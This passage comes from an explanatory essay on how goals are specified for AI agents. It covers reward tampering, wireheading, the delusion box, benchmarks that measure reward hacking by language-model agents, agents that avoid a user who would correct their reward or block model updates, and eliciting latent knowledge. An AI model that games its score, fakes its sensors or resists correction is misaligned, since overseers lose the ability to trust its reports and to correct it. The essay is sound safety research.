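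Some goals that engineers care about violate these axioms. A designer may want an agent to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit, and Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of constraint can violate independence and continuity. They also consider an agent that wants a high but predictable total. It receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1 to add. Suppose it scores each policy by the average total minus a multiple of the variance. If the multiple is above 2, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward cannot produce this policy unless the state includes the number it received.

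*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from the axioms that a designer who uses a reward function has already assumed that any two goals can be compared and that all goals fit on a common scale.

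The risk minimiser that preferred the 70/30 gamble also violates independence. It ranks X above Y, so under independence it should prefer X for certain to any gamble between the two. No reward for being in X or Y can therefore represent its goal. Preference distributions and reward functions do differ in this respect, although the difference disappears as λ grows.

### Whether reinforcement learning can explain intentional behaviour

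Friston and colleagues claim to show that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. If this is a claim about what agents do, the equivalences are strong evidence against it. The result of every move in the maze and the Tower of Hanoi was certain, so a planner with the same model and a reward of −1 per step would have found equally short routes. A large penalty for black squares would have kept it on the white ones. In the limit, the sophisticated form of active inference becomes backward induction on reward, according to a proof that Friston co-wrote.

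They also write that no reward or cost is being optimised when their agent plays Pong with intended states, but the algorithm, as they describe it, assigns a high cost to states that are off the route, and the agent chooses actions that make the expected cost low. Because a cost is a negative reward, these are also actions with a high expected reward. Their other agent learned to play by avoiding states with ambiguous readings, and a designer could use the negative of that ambiguity as a reward.

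For the neurons in the dish, they argue instead that nobody can reward such a culture, because nobody knows what it would find rewarding. That is a good reason not to assume a particular reward, but it does not rule one out. The experimenters stimulated the cells unpredictably after a miss, and if the cells act to avoid this, predictable stimulation meets the usual definition of a reward. Sajid and colleagues complain that this definition is circular, since it counts whatever reinforces behaviour as a reward.

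For an agent that knows its state, a designer can make almost any behaviour optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the action the agent would have taken anyway and 0 for every other action. Such a reward function exists even for an agent that takes a bad shortcut. It doesn't explain the agent's behaviour, because the designer has to work out the agent's choices before writing the reward function. Bowling and colleagues object similarly that defining goals by behaviour leaves intelligence with little to do except carry out a policy that somebody has already specified.

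The more defensible claim, which is about mechanism, is that an intentional agent represents an endpoint and uses it to choose its actions. Psychologists test for something close to this. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit. A planner would pass this test whether its goal was a reward function or an intended state, so passing doesn't show which specification it uses.

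Uncertain shortcuts could better distinguish inductive planning from reward maximisation. Inductive planning with a low threshold would lead an agent to repeatedly accept a small chance of arriving early, at the risk of never arriving. A reward maximiser with an accurate model would do so only if it valued saving time very highly.

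## Gaming the reward or the sensor that reports it

An agent can score well without doing what its designer wanted, either because the reward function scores the wrong thing or because the agent interferes with the process that produces the score, for example by covering a sensor or editing a program. Researchers call the second problem reward tampering. People use "reward hacking" for both. A better description of the goal fixes the first problem, but it does not stop an agent whose goal is the signal itself.

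### Rewards that score the wrong thing

The robot that moved back and forth between rooms 3 and 4 to collect a bonus had a badly chosen reward. Its designer had rewarded a step towards the goal as if it were part of the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a small world where even a slight mistake of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour. An agent starts in a common state that it seldom manages to leave. When it does leave, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, collects a large reward in a final state, and returns to the common state.

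Suppose the large reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the large reward, gives that state a reward of 1 instead of −1. The agent can then earn 1 per step by staying there, compared with about 0.21 for completing the circuit. By the designer's real standard, staying there loses 1 per step, and no policy does worse. Van Roy presents a theorem that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

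Reward functions learned from people can contain the same mistake. Van Roy describes one trained on people's comparisons of short clips from the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent that maximised this reward stopped at the top of the ladder. Van Roy explains that people favour clips that show progress, so the learned reward assigns value to the progress itself.

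A different form of goal would not have helped. If the designer had marked room 4 as the intended state because it is next to the dock, the robot would have stopped in room 4.

### The lamp and the dock

Suppose the designer makes the sensor reading the reward. The robot earns 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" at every time step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no end to the task. From room 2 it can reach the lamp in one move and then read "on" forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going to the dock is worth

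0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.95/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 7.79,

so the robot goes to the lamp. A robot that was already at the dock would stay there, because staying is worth 9.5 and the walk back to the lamp is worth only 7.43. But with a discount factor above about 0.982, it would leave the dock for the lamp, so greater patience makes its behaviour worse.

An agent with a preference of 0.9 for "on" makes the same choice. Its expected free energy is 0.105 per step at the lamp, where the reading is certain, and 0.215 at the dock. If it considers all 27 three-move plans and adds up their probabilities, it has a 93% probability of going left.

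| What the robot pursues | Lamp | Dock | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total of sensor readings | 10 | 7.79 | Lamp |
| Preference of 0.9 for "on" (expected free energy per step there, lower is better) | 0.105 | 0.215 | Lamp |
| Highest total reward, with 1 for each step in room 5 | 0 | 8.1 | Dock |
| Preference of 0.9 for room 5 (expected free energy per step there, lower is better) | 3.689 | 0.304 | Dock |
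| Room 5 as intended state (penalty on the first move, lower is better) | 6.9 | 0 | Dock |

The robot with an intended state ignores the lamp, provided its model distinguishes the two rooms and it has no strong competing preference for light. A reward maximiser whose reward depends on the room also ignores the lamp. The lamp's attraction therefore depends on whether the robot's goal refers to readings or to states, and both reinforcement learning and active inference allow either kind of goal.

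The lamp was already in the building, so the robot exploits a bad sensor without altering it. If the robot could use one move to attach a small light over the sensor, the sensor would then read "on" in any room. That plan is also worth 10, and the robot could still use it after the designer removed the lamp.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau gave this problem a general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace the world's output with anything the agent likes. They based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable world and would need unlimited computing power. A lack of intelligence therefore could not explain the agents' behaviour.

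| Agent | What it counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A high reward, which is part of its observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | A sequence of observations that satisfies its goal | Produces the shortest such sequence |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

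Suppose the reinforcement learning agent gives probability P to the box's existence. Using the box is then worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward the agent expects without the box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, and about 95% for one that expects 0.95. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent that sure. They present their results as arguments, not complete proofs.

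The goal-seeking agent resembles an active inference agent with preferred observations, and the knowledge-seeking agent resembles one that acts only for information. Expected free energy combines the two motives, but the information motive may be too weak to stop the agent from faking its sensor readings. When the robot did not know whether it was in room 4 or room 5, moving right had an expected free energy of 0.215, and staying to take a real reading had 0.709. Covering the sensor with a light would give the robot no information, but would score 0.105, which is lower and therefore better than either. The ambiguity term also favours the fake signal, because a covered sensor always gives the same reading.

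An agent that deludes itself could still do harm. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. Once the reinforcement learning agent controls its reward, it can lose reward only if something changes that program. Under simple conditions, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but that agent would have no particular interest in reaching a dock.

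### Goals computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy that keeps the designer's goal. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from that model. If h is the history of actions and observations, and z is a possible history of latent states, the utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z),

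where the sum runs over all the z that the model allows. A fake reading does not raise this utility, because the model predicts that the agent's action will change the reading and leave the latent state as it was.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent has to predict a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 for each correct prediction, and it can overwrite its own observation of the variable at any time. If it leaves the observation alone, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the observation, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it chooses to keep observing.

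An agent in a predictable world loses its incentive to observe once it has learned an accurate model. The robot in the row of rooms can work out which room it is in without its sensor, because its moves always succeed and it knows where it started. With room 5 as its goal, it has no reason either to cover the sensor or to keep it working. It would need the sensor if its moves sometimes failed.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove a general result. The designer also has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal starts as a description, such as a person's name and photographs. The agent then has to match that description to something in its model, and it may fail.

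An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general argument. "Wireheading" refers to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat. The appendix separates the inner state of the world from whatever the agent does to its own perception. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, while one that maximises its reward signal does best by fixing the signal at 1. Hibbard replied that model-based utility functions differ in spirit from the ones in this argument, so the argument may not prove exactly what Hibbard proposed.

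### Planning by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) looked for remedies within reinforcement learning. They distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. Under their definitions, going to the lamp is gaming, because the robot does not change how the sensor's readings depend on the room it is in. Mounting a light over the sensor does change this, so it is tampering with the function's input.

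One way to analyse tampering is to draw a diagram of what causes what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a causal path leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. A designer can therefore remove the reason to tamper by removing the path. A path that remains doesn't prove that the agent has a reason to tamper.

They illustrate tampering with the reward function in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, θ, fix how much each rock and each diamond is worth. The user wants diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. They change to the correct values if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain squares. An agent at time k can evaluate a plan in two ways:

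- by the reward signals it expects to receive, Σ R(sₜ; θₜ), which depend on the settings at each future time;
- by its current reward function, Σ R(sₜ; θₖ), which applies today's settings to every future state.

An agent that plans for future reward signals changes its reward settings so that both rocks and diamonds are valuable, then collects both. An agent that plans by its current reward function gains nothing directly from changing the settings. It may still want to protect them, because its future self will act on whatever settings it has then. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of this second agent. One considers how changed settings would affect its future behaviour, so it avoids the user, who would correct them, and gathers rocks. The other plans as if it would always act on today's settings. It neither avoids the user nor changes the settings itself, so the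 user corrects them and it gathers diamonds.

The version that ignores future changes to its reward function is easier to correct, while the version that considers them does more to protect the function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore them. Their proofs assume that the reward function depends only on states and that its settings do not affect the world in any other way. The second assumption would fail if, for example, an agent could win other agents' cooperation by showing them that it had changed its goal.

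Planning with the current reward function does not prevent sensor tampering if that function takes a raw sensor reading as input, because a covered sensor would still produce a high score. Everitt and colleagues address this by adapting Hibbard's idea and computing the reward from the agent's belief about the state. The two remedies can be combined. Suppose the robot has the contact sensor that reads 1 only at the dock, and it can tape the sensor down in one move.

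| Plan from room 2 | Value by future sensor readings | Value by the current reward for being in room 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tape down the sensor and stay | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the dock | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The last column doesn't require active inference or an intended state. The robot is still a reward maximiser, but it applies its reward function to the rooms it predicts. MuZero and Dreamer instead learn to predict the reward signals they receive. If tampering raised the signal during training, their reward predictors could learn to predict high reward for tampering.

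Treating reward as a privileged observation strengthens the incentive to tamper in one respect. An agent that needs a sensor to find its way has a reason to keep that sensor accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the reward function and the agent use different observations. The robot could tape down its contact sensor and still navigate by the light.

### Whether training on reward produces an agent that seeks reward

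These arguments apply to agents that explicitly choose actions for the reward they predict. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce such agents. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. The argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations.

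Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever computations led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Turner sees no reason why the robot should want to press the button once it learns what the button does, because thoughts about the button did not guide the behaviour that training strengthened. A robot that aimed to clear up rubbish would have a reason not to press the button, since pressing it could train that aim away.

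Some theorems guarantee that a learning agent will end up maximising reward, but Turner objects that their conditions require an unrealistic amount of exploration. Training that selects for high reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. If reward always accompanies a tidy room during training, training selects equally for agents that want tidy rooms and agents that want reward.

Suppose a robot is trained in a building without the lamp, using its sensor reading as the reward, and somebody then installs the lamp in room 1. A fixed policy would still send the robot right, towards the dock, while a planner that knew about the lamp and maximised predicted readings would send it left. But if the lamp had been there during training, random exploration would soon have found it, because it is one move from the start, and training would have strengthened the habit of going there. Turner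 accepts this point about early exploration and recommends keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

If Turner is right, the reward function used to train a policy shapes the policy's goal but does not define it, so the designer has to find out what goal the policy acquired. The argument is less reassuring about planners. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward by definition, and an active inference agent that prefers high reward readings is also built to seek the signal. On this account, such an agent could be more inclined to tamper than a model-free agent trained on the same reward.

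### How often trained models exploit a flawed score

Researchers can measure gaming directly in language models that work as agents. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven such agents data-analysis tasks in which they had to build a predictive model and improve its score on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test. Two of the three kinds of task also had an honest solution. The third contained only random noise, so the honest answer was that there was nothing to predict.

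Two AI judges classified an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, although Kimi's rate was 46.8% excluding runs in which it logged no experiments. The rate was 16.3% on the random-noise task, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two. A warning against such shortcuts reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem in most of the runs where they exploited it.

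Because Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task, these rates do not measure how often the agents would cheat in ordinary work. The results also do not show that training on reward caused the behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence on that question by comparing two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning contributes, but the models' later training also differed in other ways. Across all 13 models tested, closing off the shortcuts cut the rate by 88% without reducing success on the tasks.

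Some of this behaviour tampers with the scoring process, which Thaman counts as a separate category. But a test score is not necessarily the reward that trained the model. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that, in one common sense of the term, behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it earns high reward from the function used in training. Nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether it does.

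In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner notes that models often find unintended ways to satisfy a task but sees no good evidence that they pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Turner now considers this pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it.

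Readers disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One argued that the two kinds of agent behave alike except when they can overwrite the reward directly. Another raised a borderline case: an AI told to make a program run faster replaced the timer with one that always returned zero. A third saw the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering.

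### False beliefs and changes to the model

A goal about latent states removes the direct incentive to fake a reading, but the agent still acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and could be seriously harmed without any self-delusion.

The lamp can mislead the robot in this way even if light is no longer its goal. Suppose somebody carries the switched-off robot from the dock to room 1, and its model does not allow for this. When it is switched back on, it is certain that it is in room 5, and the "on" readings fit that belief. It has no reason to leave, because it believes it has reached its intended state.

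The robot could correct this error if it had a little doubt, but waiting would be slow. If it gave room 1 a probability of 1%, it would need about 90 consecutive "on" readings before room 1 became the more likely explanation. If it instead moved right twice and read "off" after each move, the probability that it had started in room 1 would rise to 78%.

A reward function that reads the agent's model can also fail when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model that represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still reads the numbers in the old order, it now rewards the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world has changed. Ordinary retraining could cause this, as could tampering. An agent that anticipated the effect might try to prevent its designers from updating its model.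 Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as if its current model will remain in use, but the designers still have to ensure that the goal refers to the right state after an update.

The agent could also have an incentive to change its own beliefs. If the robot chose actions to maximise its future confidence that it was in room 5, and it could edit its memory, it could make itself confident while staying in room 2. If it instead chose actions by using its current model to predict which room it would actually be in, it would gain nothing from the edit.

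Even if the model is unaltered, a reward function can be wrong about what the model's beliefs represent, and the agent may then find beliefs that score well for the wrong reason. The beliefs must also contain the information required to evaluate the goal. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens but can also remove them. Training a model to predict future images therefore encourages it to track where the real diamonds are. If the pictures could never come off, or if no future observation depended on the real diamonds, training would not encourage this.

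## Whether a latent state means what the designer intended

A goal about latent states kept the robot away from the lamp, but only because the designer had written its model by hand, with separate states for room 1 and room 5. If the robot had to learn its model from its light sensor alone, it might not separate the two rooms, because the sensor nearly always reads "on" in both.

Suppose the learned model has separate states for rooms 2, 3 and 4 but a single state for rooms 1 and 5. The designer notices that the charging light is on in that state, labels it "charging" and makes it the goal. Working backwards, the planner finds that "charging" is one move to the left of room 2, so it penalises staying and moving right. If K is 6.9 and every move has the same expected free energy, the robot goes left with 99.8% probability. It then stays beside the lamp while its battery runs down. The label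 was wrong because the state covered two rooms and the designer had only one in mind. The search worked correctly, and nobody tampered with the sensor.

### Merged states in learned models

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this problem state aliasing. Different physical situations produce the same input, and the agent's internal state also fails to distinguish them. The observation may contain too little information, the model may discard an important feature during compression, or it may make poor use of past observations, as the robot's model does. Knowing that the robot moved right is usually enough to tell the lamp's room from the dock, but only if the model retains that information.

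Even models with a memory do worse as places look more alike. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) tested several such models in a maze with adjustable aliasing. At the highest level of aliasing, the best model succeeded 66% of the time, 84% as often as in the default setting. The weakest succeeded 38% of the time.

Merging is especially harmful when a mistake is irreversible. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) examined three common ways of preventing an encoder from collapsing, and with all three the embeddings still mixed tipped cups with upright ones. When the goal was 40 steps away, planning towards a goal embedding failed in 38% to 52% of trials in the cup task. If upright and tipped cups have similar embeddings, the planning objective does little to penalise tipping the cup. The paper's alternative trains the encoder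 to tell possible future states apart, which directly discourages merging.

Designers can also tie latent states to physical measurements during training. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) found that this improved planning on all four tasks tested, compared with training the model only to predict which action the robot had taken. Recording the robot's charging current would probably be enough to distinguish the dock from the lamp, but the designer has to know which measurement matters.

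Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose deriving the states from the goal instead. For example, a person crossing a road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while a person hailing a taxi needs to represent which taxis are free. The paper's "telic states" group experiences that serve a goal equally well, which keeps the distinctions that matter to the goal. All routes to a park belong together if the only goal is to get there, but the routes that pass a café form a separate group if the walker also wants coffee. However, Amir and colleagues define goals as preferences over what an agent does and observes, so their method could separate the rooms only if the robot's experience differed between them. A battery gauge would provide that difference, but with only the light sensor, the lamp would still look at least as good as the dock.

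The Tower of Hanoi agent of Friston and colleagues avoided this problem even though it learned part of its model, as did a related model in *Supervised structure learning* (2023). In both, each latent state corresponded to one recognisable arrangement of the balls, so a designer who marked a state as the target knew what it meant. When a network learns its own states from video, the designer may not know what each state means.

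### When the agent replaces its model

A correct label can also lose its meaning if the agent later adopts a different model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or things that a model distinguishes. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it no longer has an obvious way to evaluate the goal.

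A goal about observations survives a change of model because the agent keeps the same sensors. But de Blanc considers such goals unsatisfactory, since designers care about the world and an agent may manipulate a signal that stands in for it. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because the goals that best survive a change of model also give the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors.

De Blanc's answer was to translate the goal. An algorithm looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones, and for a second map in the opposite direction. It chooses both maps so that each model, after translation, predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible, as measured by the KL divergence. A new state s′ then has the utility

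U′(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) U(s).

In a small test, an agent believed that it was in a corridor with four locations and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It could see whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovered that the corridor had five locations. The best of ten runs of the algorithm produced this translation:

| Location in the new model | Matching location in the old model | Utility |
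|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 (the goal) | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

Translation also preserves mistakes. If the robot with the merged state later learned a model with five separate rooms, a faithful translation would map both room 1 and room 5 to "charging". The lamp and the dock would have equal utility, and the robot would still go to the lamp, even though the better model would contain the distinction the designer wanted.

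### The pointers problem

Translation becomes harder when one of the models belongs to a person. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from their senses. They want these things to be a certain way in reality, not just to believe that they are.

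But a latent variable may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI would not satisfy that wish by convincing the person that ghosts are happy, and it can't find any ghosts to help. Even with less fanciful wishes, an AI that uses the person's model may make wrong predictions, while a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

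The robot's designer has the same difficulty on a small scale. The designer chose room 5 as the intended state, believing that the robot would charge there. If the dock has no power, the robot can reach room 5 and fulfil the goal as written while its battery runs down.

Wentworth later helped to develop a partial reply. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variables fully explain the connection between those parts. A latent variable Λ is then certain to translate if it meets two conditions:

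- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately one, because separate regions of the gas give the same temperature and are otherwise nearly independent. The proof works because any variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ must carry all the information they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition guarantees translation. The other agent could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, so a variable is guaranteed to translate only if it can be computed from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be computable from X₂ alone.

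The theorem helps show what is wrong with the robot's merged state. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in any room, stays there, and takes two batches of 100 light readings. Either batch nearly always reveals whether it is at the lamp, at the dock or in a middle room, because the dock produces 100 "on" readings in a row only 0.6% of the time. The three-way distinction is therefore close to being a natural latent. Any model that fully explains the connection between the batches must determine which of the three locations the robot is in, leaving at most about 0.02 bits of uncertainty. The merged state leaves 0.4 bits. It also fails to explain the connection, since even given that state, an "off" in the first batch makes "off" readings more likely in the second.

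A designer could look for such unexplained connections as a sign that a model has merged two situations. But the theorem would not help identify room 3 as a goal, because the readings never distinguish it from rooms 2 and 4. Wentworth and Lorell also note that natural latents do not always exist. When they do, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

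Suppose the agent's model does distinguish the dock from the lamp, but nobody knows which numbers represent the distinction. The designer could train the model to answer questions about what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the predictions that look best. Some action sequences would let a thief take the diamond but leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that picture correctly, the AI's model must represent the tampering somewhere. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the model's internal state.

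The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the model and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when the video is misleading, which is when the designers most need a correct answer.

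The same thing could happen with the robot. Its designer might train a reporter to answer "Is the robot at its dock?" in a building without the lamp. A reporter that only checked whether a person would see the light on would do well in training, but it would give the wrong answer in the lamp's room, even if the model represented the robot's position correctly.

Christiano and colleagues propose remedies and then look for a case that would defeat each one.

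| Proposed remedy | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and labels the results | It reasons as well as the best-informed person could, but misses tampering that no person would understand |
| AI assistants improve people's understanding of the world | Training may still discover useful facts more cheaply than people can learn them |
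| People adopt the model that makes the best predictions | That model may have no variable for "diamond" |
| Training penalises complicated reporters | A very large predictive model may make direct translation more complicated than simulating a person |

They were more hopeful about penalising the reporter's computation time, because a direct translator can reuse the predictive model's work. They could not rule out that some training set would make direct translation faster than simulating a human. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. A human simulator could defeat this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find plausible.

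These counterexamples only have to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works for any model that training might produce. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that the worst case may be uncommon: children learn words from a few examples, neural networks contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks often develop similar representations. Christiano and colleagues accept that AI models may mostly use human concepts, but think models could become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

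### Goals that people can inspect and limit

Goals in a state space may be safer than other kinds, even without a guarantee that the states mean what the designer intended. A designer can read an explicit intended state before the agent acts. They can also examine the predicted route and prohibit some of the states on it, as Friston and colleagues did with the black squares in their maze. The designer has no comparable way to check or constrain a goal that exists only implicitly in the weights of a trained policy.

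*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), by Friston, Maxwell Ramstead and others, proposes networks of people and active inference agents. Parts of each agent's generative model would serve as a common frame of reference, allowing the agents to share beliefs and pursue shared goals. If "dock" referred to the same thing in the robot's model and the designer's, the designer could write a goal about it with more confidence. But agents that share a model can still have conflicting interests. For example, two identical robots in a building with one dock would disagree about which of them should use it.

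Nobody appears to have shown in full that planning towards latent states is safer than the alternatives. Friston and colleagues recommended inductive planning because it lets an agent plan far ahead efficiently, but these capabilities do not by themselves make the agent safe. Inspection and limits also depend on the latent states meaning what the designer intended. For example, the designer of the robot that merged the lamp and the dock into one state could not prohibit the lamp without also prohibiting the dock.

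A more detailed goal might make such errors easier to detect. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests thinking of a goal as a generative model of how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they can score any possible world, but usually from a few simple features. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together without being able to say how far a given building falls short of it. Similarly, a rocket can correct its course towards a target without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be.

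An intended state also specifies a destination without scoring the alternatives, but lacks this internal detail. A goal-model for the robot might include the contacts touching, current flowing and the battery filling up, most of which would be missing at the lamp. One reader of Ngo's essay argued that such structure would also help an agent repair its goal after an ontological crisis, because the agent could infer from the remaining parts what a missing part had been for.

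Ngo describes the idea as not yet fully formed. Goal-models also don't specify how to choose between a likely modest success and an unlikely complete one. Ngo suggests this can be the wrong question for an artist with a single vision, but the robot needs an answer whenever it must choose between walking and taking an unreliable lift.

### Finding and editing goals in trained networks

These proposals assume that the designer can write the goal directly into the agent. In an inductive planner, the designer does this by marking the intended state with a 1 in a list. A neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning has no equivalent place to write the goal, and the reward function only shapes the goal the policy acquires, so the designer needs a way to find that goal and, if necessary, change it.

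*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through text-based grids towards a goal square. In one test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

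They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred, but even on the largest, 15 × 15 grids, they placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average. Of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been efficient on the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal, and an observer could not have learned this from the agent's behaviour alone.

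Changing the agent's course was harder than reading its map. Arghal and colleagues copied activity from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the agent's choices only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Other researchers have found similar gaps:

- *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) located activity that predicted how decisively an agent would choose. Replacing a small part of it with activity from another run never produced the intended change of action. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 words or word fragments of the agent's reasoning did so in 20.8% of cases.
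- *STAGE* (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, on 100 examples in which the researchers swapped the target object. A probe could read the target from the network, but copying in the activity for the other target had little effect on the robot's actions. The paper treats this test as preliminary.

Some edits do work. Changing the plan inside the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues usually sent it along a different route. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a language model writing code. Each prompt listed two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, and found 122 in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B whose output represented the next task. When they copied these outputs from a run on a Python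 program into a run on a C++ program, the model usually began the same task, but wrote it in C++. This suggests that the heads represented what to do and not just which words to write next.

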